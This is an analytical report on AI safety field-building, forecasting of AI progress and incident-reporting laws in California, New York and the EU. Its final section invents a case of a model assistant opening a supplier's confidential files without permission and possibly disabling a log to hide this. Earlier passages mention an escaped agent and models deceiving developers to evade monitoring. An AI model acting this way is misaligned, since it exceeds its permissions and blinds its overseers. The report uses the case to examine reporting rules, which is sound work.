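Training programmes are growing faster than the field has grown. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, more than three times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 estimate. They expect only about 300 fellows in all other areas, including policy.

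Money is growing quickly too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these figures, as of November 1:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
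| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money appears twice because funders give through one another, and Coefficient's billion covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that includes its safety work. Even if the true total for 2026 is considerably lower, funding has probably at least doubled in a year, though only part of it pays for recruitment and training.

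### Where the trainees end up

The most useful survey is from 2024, when MATS asked the alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing and 72 (46%) replied. Richards reported that 49% of the respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control (control means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned). Another 29% did alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful.

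Alumni who left for capabilities work may have been less willing to tell MATS. If one in ten of the 85 or so who didn't reply had moved into capabilities, the true share would be about 6%. The share may be higher still. Someone from MATS commented on Bergal's post that eight alumni work in safety roles for every one in capabilities, based on data that tracks careers over time. MATS advertises that about 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, which at that ratio would put about 10% in capabilities work.

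MATS also says that more than 200 alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AISI, RAND and METR. That figure combines developers, a government institute and nonprofits, without giving the share at each. Someone who thinks safety work at developers is harmful would want that breakdown, and would count many of these placements as failures.

A 2025 survey of MATS alumni got 123 replies, mostly from recent fellows, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. All four would help just as much with an application to a capabilities team.

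None of this shows what people would have done without the programme. In 2023, Coefficient surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that Coefficient's team was funding as one of the four main influences on their careers, and 25% named a university group. This is good evidence that these programmes reach the people who end up in the field. But Coefficient was asking about careers that its own grants were meant to shape, and the survey mostly missed people who had tried a student group and lost interest.

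### A model with 80 and 10 entrants

The sign of a training programme depends on a few quantities:

net effect = a × S × v − b × C × h.

S people enter safety work and C people enter capabilities work. Each safety entrant does v of good, and each capabilities entrant does h of harm. The fractions a and b adjust for what would have happened anyway: a is the share of the safety entrants who would not have entered without the programme, and b is the same for capabilities. The programme does net harm if

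h / v > (a × S) / (b × C).

Suppose a programme sends 80 people into safety and 10 into capabilities, and none of them would have gone otherwise. It does net harm only if one capabilities entrant does more than eight times as much harm as a safety entrant does good. The adjustment can move that figure a long way:

| What would have happened anyway | Extra people in safety | Extra people in capabilities | Harm ratio at which the sign flips |
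|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would have entered | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| Half of the safety entrants would have | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Half of both groups would have | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| 90% of the safety entrants would have | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Half of the safety entrants and 80% of the capabilities entrants would have | 40 | 2 | 20 |

If both groups shrink by the same proportion, the ratio stays at 8 and only the size of the effect changes. The 90% row uses 80,000 Hours' cautious assumption that BlueDot's courses made each person only about 10% more likely to join the field. BlueDot would still be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. But if all the capabilities entrants had entered because of the programme, very little harm from each would be enough to cancel the gain.

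That row is probably too pessimistic, because AI companies recruit aggressively and pay well, so many of the capabilities entrants would have gone into that work without the programme. Some of the 80 might also have gone into capabilities. If 12 of them would have, the programme has kept 12 people out of capabilities work and put 10 in, so it can't do net harm by adding people to that work.

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, thinks its fellows should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor will take them on. If he is right, many fellows would have tried to enter the field anyway, and much of the benefit of MATS comes from making them better at the work, which raises v rather than a.

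The MATS commenter thinks one new safety researcher offsets perhaps 100 new capabilities researchers, and also considers 10 a reasonable answer. On either figure, h / v is at most 0.1 and every row of the table is positive. The usual reason for such estimates is that the safety field is much smaller, which another commenter illustrates with invented numbers. If there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, a programme that sends 500 people to each side improves the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10:1 to 7:1.

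This argument assumes that the ratio of researchers is what matters, and that safety research doesn't itself speed up AI. It also uses the effect of the typical entrant, although a few people account for much of the harm. Suppose nine of the ten capabilities entrants each do as much harm as a safety entrant does good, and the tenth founds a company and does 100 times as much. The average harm is then 10.9 times the good done by a safety entrant, which is enough to make even the first row negative. Some people may also do far more good than the typical safety entrant. A fellow may found a safety organisation that would not otherwise exist, as one MATS alumnus said of the evaluation group Apollo Research.

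### Why Habryka closed the Lightcone offices

Habryka helped run an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. Between 500 and 600 people used it over a year and a half, and rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. In January 2023 he and his colleague Ben Pace told users that the office would close, and they later published their messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

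Habryka wrote that the office made sense only if the community around it was roughly on track to solve the problem. He had doubted this for some time, and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a prominent donor to the same causes, made him doubt it much more. He now thought growing the community was likely enough to be harmful that he couldn't justify the effort.

His largest worry was that people who feared AI had done a great deal to build it. He thought ideas and people from the safety community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hearing about the danger seemed to make people want to race to build AI. He also found it hard to tell whether Anthropic's leaders deserved the trust their plan required.

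Habryka had a similar worry about safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce more of the kinds of answers people rate highly, began partly as alignment research. He guessed that it had removed an obstacle to selling language models, brought in a lot of investment, and perhaps started a race between Microsoft and Google. The technique could also make a misaligned model seem well behaved, so that people would take misalignment less seriously.

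Safety research could also backfire under the opposite assumption. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (p(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) argues that safety measures slow down whoever adopts them, so without regulation, reckless companies would overtake cautious ones. Karnofsky had the same fear about standards. Each argument could be true of some techniques, but the two are unlikely to be true of the same one. Every developer will adopt a method that makes products easier to sell, which may speed them all up. If a method takes extra time or money, it won't spread by itself, but laws requiring it would remove the advantage reckless companies gain by skipping it. Someone choosing what to train people in could therefore ask which kind of technique the trainees are likely to produce.

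Habryka also complained about how money and status affected people's thinking. Some researchers told him they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley. Influential people asked him to delete harmless posts from LessWrong to protect reputations. People increasingly needed machine learning skills to be taken seriously, and it was hard to get a hearing for proposals such as slowing AI down. He regretted giving in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the office. Pace added that more newcomers seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job.

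He admitted that some of this might be ordinary resentment that his community had become more professional. But selection has become more formal since. For its empirical research track in summer 2026, MATS multiplied an applicant's score for research skills by 0.6 if their experience was distant from the projects they had applied for. This is sensible if the aim is to fill existing projects with capable people, but someone with an unfamiliar approach will find it harder to get in.

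There is less evidence that growth has lowered standards for jobs. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and they said there were too few senior people to supervise all the juniors, so hiring was extremely selective. They gave the most weight to having worked with the candidate or knowing someone they trusted who had. This keeps weak researchers out of jobs, but it also favours people already in the network.

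Habryka has since become more selective about field-building but has not given up on it. In July 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, which expects to direct about $45 million in its first funding round. When a commenter on Bergal's post suggested that field-building had done net harm if it was responsible for the three big developers, Habryka called this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with warning about the danger for years and with being a place people turn to for advice.

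Bergal agrees, and adds that so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons that any further speed-up from field-building will be small. This seems right about ordinary recruits, though it may not hold for the founders of a decade ago. The argument is therefore weaker as a defence of field-building's whole record. Bergal also concedes that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, putting off potential allies or giving influence to the wrong people.

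Habryka now expects some programmes to be extremely good for the world and others extremely bad. As a rough test, he distinguishes programmes that mostly send people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power from those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

### The dispute over safety jobs at developers

By that test, Remmelt Ellen would fail a programme that sent people to DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, even to work on safety. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), he argues that safety researchers can't keep up as their colleagues make models more complex and connect them to more systems. He says their methods also help to sell products, and their studies of dangerous abilities may give colleagues ideas for building them. He also argues that managers can reassign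 researchers to work they never signed up for, and that long hours among well-paid colleagues wear down their independence. Finally, he says a visible safety team helps the company to recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

Ellen was also angry with 80,000 Hours, which listed jobs at these companies as handpicked ways to work on the world's most pressing problems. Some were in product engineering or IT support. The organisation removed one listing after he complained. In a reply to the post, its representative said it disagreed and thought that even a non-safety job at such a company could be the best step for some readers. In an article on the subject, the organisation also told readers to take enormous care before joining a company that might do huge harm, but Ellen doubted that many people read it before clicking on a vacancy.

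The usual defence is that somebody will take the job anyway, so it is better if that person worries about the risks. One commenter adds that beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, so a few persuasive people can shift the whole organisation's views. The commenter even recommends capabilities jobs, because a worried engineer is harder to dismiss than a member of the safety team.

But if someone else would have done nearly the same work, the worried employee's impact is only the difference between what the two would do. That makes the harm small, and the good may be small as well. Ellen objects to considering applicants one at a time. If career advisers and the wider safety community all stopped endorsing these jobs, he argues, the companies would lose a source of talent and, more importantly, of respectability. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join them.

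One person's decision can do slight good even if a community's habit of making the same decision does harm. The formula above doesn't capture this because it includes the number of people but not the reputation they lend to an employer. A critic could add a term for this effect, but nobody has estimated its size. A boycott might also leave these companies with fewer people willing to object.

People also disagree about whether insiders will speak up. Ellen said in 2024 that he knew of no researcher who had blown the whistle on a developer. A commenter replied that there was nothing to report yet and that people would come forward once the danger was close. Ellen thought that would be too late, because the companies would by then be rich and politically entrenched. Later events partly support both sides. Companies did strengthen safeguards after bad test results, which requires insiders who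 run the tests and colleagues who listen to them. But at OpenAI, one team spotted an agent on the internet early on, and this didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

A developer can also be a training ground for future government testers, but only if people leave again, and the salary makes that harder.

### Shortages in government and auditing

Programmes can avoid much of this dispute by training people for other employers. Governments and outside evaluators are short of technical staff, but the estimates for 2026 imply nearly seven fellows in research for every one in all other fields combined.

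More technical graduates won't automatically fill the gap. The people MATS interviewed said that many strong candidates for policy jobs didn't know which agencies exist or how rules get made, and that this is hard to learn from reading. They recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. MATS conducted fewer interviews about governance than about research, so this finding is less certain, but it fits 80,000 Hours' experience. One three-month policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, while the institute behind it received only a few good ones for a job helping to run it.

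### Training juniors while AI does more of the research

The case for training researchers also depends on how long they will be useful. A commenter on Bergal's post guesses that half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter expects AI to outperform top experts by 2028 and would already spend less on the early stages of the pipeline.

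If AI overtakes most junior researchers two years from now, someone who needs a year of courses and fellowships will do one year of useful research, while an experienced engineer who needs three months of training will do 21 months. A first-year student who plans to finish a degree first will do none. Bergal accepts this argument for school pupils but says some university students have done useful work within a year of getting involved.

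The employers in the MATS interviews expected demand to fall within two to five years for juniors who carry out other people's experiments. Senior engineers already got more out of AI tools because they noticed when generated code was badly designed, whereas juniors often accepted code that somebody then had to rewrite. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can open new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. The judgment this requires takes years to develop, and people have usually developed it by doing the junior work that AI is taking over.

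Other commenters reply that people in AI safety do most of their good by explaining the situation to others, advising officials and helping rivals to coordinate, rather than through research. They add that AI may be slower to replace people in this work. The sceptic grants that the argument applies much less to policy and communication, but points out that a newcomer who can't contribute to research will find it harder to attract mentors.

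If AI overtakes junior safety researchers, it will overtake junior capabilities researchers at about the same time. Both v and h would then fall, so the sign may not change, but the programme would achieve less for its money. The benefits people bring an employer just by working there, including trust and a good reputation, may outlast their usefulness as researchers. In that case, Ellen's complaint would matter more than the head count.

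Some funders and programmes are already adjusting. Kairos is using part of a new $50 million grant from Coefficient to help new organisations start, and MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders. But MATS is also moving to three fellowships a year, which only makes sense if it expects people to remain useful for some time.

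## Forecasting AI and tracking its progress

How much a training programme achieves depends partly on when AI will overtake its graduates. How quickly governments should hire also depends partly on such timing. Forecasters try to predict when AI will reach these milestones, and monitors measure its progress so far. Their work only produces information, but it could still do harm because investors, generals and rival companies read it too.

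### What forecasters and monitors produce

Some forecasters publish dated probabilities, such as a 25% chance of reaching a milestone by 2039. Others write scenarios. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story with two endings, called "slowdown" and "race". They said they were trying to predict events, not recommend them.

Monitors collect data on trends. Epoch AI, for example, tracks models, chip sales, data centres and AI companies, and also runs its own tests. The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it:

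1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For some it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent tries each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes people time t.

The curve has the form

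p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is 40 hours and β is 1 (an invented value), the model succeeds on half of the tasks that take people a working week, and on 80% of those that take ten hours.

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It doesn't mean that AI can do a week of somebody's job, because METR chose well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, and the human testers came to each one without prior context, like a freelancer on the first day.

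### Where the time horizon stands

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to finish tasks of about ten working weeks a year from now, compared with about 3.3 weeks at the older rate.

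Time horizon estimates for individual models are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's early 2026 estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

The trend is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR handles the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is only about four months of progress.

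Extrapolating the trend is riskier than measuring it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The same distance on METR's chart can therefore represent different increases in difficulty.

Progress in real jobs may also be much slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of the METR trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gave the best models of September 1 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When Naam compared the same models, the gaps were still 33-fold and 41-fold. Critics objected that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If more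 than a fifth are, no model can reach 80%. They also suggested that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's everyday work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's time horizon is good evidence of rapid progress on software tasks with clear answers, but it can't be used to predict when AI will replace the people who choose what to research.

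### How a forecast could reduce risk

Because governments need years to build testing institutes, an early warning is worth more than an accurate one that arrives late. The warning doesn't have to be confident. If preparing costs c and being caught unprepared costs L, preparing is worthwhile when the probability of needing it satisfies

p > c / L.

Suppose this threshold is 1% for hiring testers and 30% for halting AI development. Two forecasters who put the probability at 10% and 60% would then both support hiring testers, but only the second would support a halt. Forecasts therefore matter most for expensive or drastic measures. They also matter for timing, because a company that pauses years too early may have nothing useful to study during the pause and may find it harder to pause again.

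Forecasts and measurements can also give negotiators a common set of facts. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip notes that the METR chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research for governments. The rival forecasters who wrote the joint statement on policy were also working on measurements that would show early which of their two predicted futures was arriving. Such measurements would also help rival states if each state trusted whoever made them.

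### How *AI 2027*'s authors changed their dates

All this depends on how much weight the forecasts can bear. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* gives two sets of median dates for strong AGI:

| Author | At publication, April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

Within seven months, all three dates had moved later by two to four years. A year after that, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

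That date does not belong in the table as a third column because the milestones differ. A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Strong AGI has to match top people at virtually everything. The "automated coder" in the group's spring forecast was a lower bar than either, since it covered only software engineering. The nearest equivalent to strong AGI in the new update is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. The update gives this a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so its dates are close to Kokotajlo's original one and years earlier than the dates he and Lifland gave the previous November.

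Their main reason was a METR study that estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this happening by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

The group deserves credit for reporting such a large surprise, which is a good reason both to change a forecast and not to rely heavily on the new dates. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3x and 3x, and warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

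Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their group's own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Kokotajlo's earlier record is also good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his older scenario of the years up to 2026 as garbled in places but basically reasonable as a history of what followed.

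More cautious forecasters have instead underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a 20% chance that it would pass 40 hours, the length of a working week. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel, polled in April and May, forecast when most panelists would agree that AI can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records).

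The experts gave only an 80% chance that it would happen this century. Without assuming that it will, their answers imply an even chance by the late 2050s. AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 without meeting the panel's definition, so those two forecasts are compatible. But AI that beats top experts at everything would easily meet the panel's standard of ability, so the forecasts do disagree on that point.

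Some of the difference may come from timing, since the panel answered six months before METR's study of Anthropic. The panel's short-term record suggests it was also too cautious. It expected the best 80% time horizon to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. The median expert didn't expect 8 hours until 2030, although a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would go from 3 to 8 hours in about five months.

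A government could reasonably take both groups seriously and plan for a range from 2027 to beyond 2050. Planning for only one end would be hard to justify.

### Do forecasts attract money and rivals?

The case critics cite most is *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Around the same time he was setting up an investment firm to profit from AI's rise, and by summer 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

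The timing fits a story in which the essay caused the recommendation, but it fits coincidence as well. Suppose the recommendation had a probability of p₀ without the essay and p₁ with it, and that the essay could only have made it more likely. Given that it happened, the chance that the essay made the difference is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The chance that the outcome depended on the essay is one in six if the essay raised the probability from 50% to 60%, and five in six if it raised it from 10% to 60%. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the commission would have done without the essay. Drafts from before June 2024, or testimony from its members about where the idea came from, could help settle that. The United States had already restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, so the probability without the essay was probably not tiny.

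The fund's direct effect on AI development was probably small. Large technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and a fund that buys listed shares mostly pays other shareholders. The essay and METR's chart may have influenced other investors more. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting the chart. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing AI companies' share prices just before and after each METR update, or by asking investors what they believed beforehand.

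The usual reply is that developers and specialist investors already know most of this, while governments don't. Christiano made the same argument about test results. Naam's comparison supports the claim about developers, because OpenAI and Google have internal data that isn't in any public chart. The reply is weaker for ordinary investors and armed forces, who may learn as much from a forecast as a safety regulator does.

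### FrontierMath and Mechanize

Some critics worry more about who pays forecasters and later hires them than about the forecasts themselves. In November 2024 Epoch AI presented FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Six weeks later, on the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had funded the project. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder.

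Some suspected that OpenAI had used its access to get a better score. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. This is weak evidence for the suspicion, because OpenAI had used more computing power and a different selection of problems in its own test. A better check is to compare a model's results on problems OpenAI had seen with its results on equally hard problems that Epoch had withheld. If the model did much better on the first set, access probably helped.

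Also in April 2025, three people left Epoch to found Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and aims to automate all work. Donors who had funded Epoch to inform the public about AI were dismayed that its former staff were trying to speed AI up.

It is less clear that Epoch caused this. The founders might have started a similar company without working there, and other companies were already selling training environments. Epoch's influence would be clearer if the founders' methods came directly from its research, or if investors backed them because of their reputation there. The harm from one such departure can be large, as with the rare trainee who founds an AI company, but it has to be weighed against everything Epoch publishes. Hong's finding about everyday work is unflattering to developers, which is some evidence that Epoch hasn't started promoting them.

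### Forecasts that change what they predict

A vivid scenario could help bring about the events it describes. If officials read that a race with China is coming, they may start preparing to win it, and Chinese officials may respond.

Suppose the chance of a race is 30% if nobody publishes anything, and that publishing a forecast of f adds k × f to it. A forecaster who wants to be right has to choose f so that f = 0.3 + k × f, which gives

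f = 0.3 / (1 − k).

With k = 0.25, the answer is 40%. The forecast is then perfectly accurate, but publishing it has raised the chance of a race by ten percentage points. With k = −0.5, the answer is 20%, because people who read the warning act to prevent a race. So you can't tell from a forecaster's accuracy whether publication did harm.

What people said before reading a forecast is better evidence of whether it backfired than what they said afterward. *AI 2027* may have strengthened Vice President J. D. Vance's views on AI, but it didn't create them. In a Paris speech in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he had already dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued for American leadership in AI. In May he said he had read the scenario, and in the same interview he worried that China would not join a pause, which on its own could suggest that the forecast had backfired.

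Forecasters have also used the attention to argue against racing. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, and the November update calls for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. Whether k is positive or negative probably depends on the reader. A president who wants to dominate AI will draw a different lesson than one who fears losing control of it.

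### Missed dates

Bad forecasts may also lead people to stop listening. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared that the "doomer narratives" of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. That November, *AI 2027* added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI, while its median forecasts were somewhat later. A title with a year in it doesn't convey that a forecaster with a median of 2031 expects 2027 to pass without AGI.

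Sacks had long been sceptical of such warnings, so his remark is poor evidence that a missed date changed anyone's mind. A survey of the same officials before and after a date passed would be better evidence. Congress showed more interest in AI safety in late 2026 than a year earlier, when the forecasters had just moved their dates back, which suggests that the delay did no lasting damage. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, that will be a harder test, because this time the forecasters have called for drastic action based on that date.

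Forecasters can limit the damage from wrong forecasts by publishing the whole range of dates they consider plausible, defining the milestone, and saying beforehand what would change their minds. They can't remove it, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will be wrong about three in ten of the events they give a 70% chance.

### Publishing or briefing in private

A forecaster who fears attracting investors or provoking rivals could brief officials privately. That would keep the most exciting claims out of the news and let officials see confidential evidence. But nobody outside the briefing could correct a mistake, whereas ErnestScribbler could test METR's trend because METR publishes its data and code. Private briefings also favour people with access to the right officials, and a foreign government has little reason to believe figures it can't check.

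METR published its study of Anthropic with some of the evidence redacted. Lifland and colleagues then made the study the main basis for a public forecast, so their readers have to trust a number they can't trace to its source. A sensible approach would be to publish measurements, definitions and forecasts, and to brief governments privately on details that would help a rival build AI faster. In METR's case, officials could ask for the redacted evidence.

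Disclosing who pays for the work is easier and has fewer drawbacks. If Epoch had named OpenAI as a funder from the start, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part knowing this, and readers could have treated o3's score with more caution. Readers of a market forecast should likewise know if its author owns shares that will rise when people believe it. But disclosure wouldn't have kept the FrontierMath solutions from OpenAI. That would have required independent funding or a set of problems that no developer could see. Disclosure also covers only existing interests, so it can't warn anyone that a researcher will leave to found a company next year.

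## Laws on incident reporting and safety disclosure

Forecasters and outside evaluators depend heavily on what AI companies choose to tell them. California and the European Union now require companies to disclose some of this information, and New York will from January 1, 2027. All three require companies to publish some information and report other information privately to the authorities. The laws differ most in what they count as an incident.

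### Publishing and reporting

A transparency requirement makes a company publish information, while a reporting requirement makes it inform a government body. Winter and Bullock point out that academics, independent researchers and campaign groups can examine a published document, so it gets more scrutiny than one agency could give it. But a confidential report can include details that would help thieves or rivals if published.

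They think states can reasonably handle publication rules if Congress doesn't act, but would rather have the federal government collect confidential reports. Few states can store these reports securely or make much use of them. California and New York decided to collect some of these reports anyway.

### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about the risk. The leading companies already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the main change is that a company now faces a penalty if it doesn't follow its own. The company still writes the framework, though, and may weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

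A large developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments, and of outside evaluators' role in them, with each new model. Normally every three months, it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This partly addresses Kokotajlo's worry about powerful systems that the public hasn't heard of, though only officials see the summary.

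Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to revise it, and signed the revisions on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the revisions bring the act into line with California's law. The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The revised text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, cuts both maximums by at least 90%. But it also creates an office that can write further rules, and large developers have to pay the office's costs.

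The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act requires these developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the exact deadlines are in the Code of Practice. Companies may sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show it some other way.

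| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 for the duties, August 2026 for enforcement |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 computing operations in training | Same | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Developers of any size |
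| What companies publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same, with a more detailed framework | Under the Code, summaries of both where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What counts as an incident | Mainly death, injury or catastrophe, plus some deception by a model | Same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
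| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | No separate deadline |
| What stays confidential | Incident reports and internal-use summaries; anonymised annual overview from 2027 | Same, with the overview from 2028 | Trade secrets and other confidential information |
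| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU dates follow the timetable in the Act as passed in 2024.

California can seek a penalty of at most 0.01% of annual revenue for one violation by a company with $10 billion in revenue, while the EU can seek up to 3%. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents in both states, but only large developers can be penalized for failing to report.

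California and New York let companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### An invented incident

Suppose a large developer lets its staff try out an unreleased model as an office assistant. The model copies a supplier's confidential files, which it had no permission to open, because this helps it finish a task. Nobody is hurt, and an engineer notices two days later.

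California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control.
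3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The copied files fit none of these categories, so the company doesn't have to report them. If the model had also switched off a log to hide what it did, the fourth category might apply, and the company would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. But the company itself would first judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

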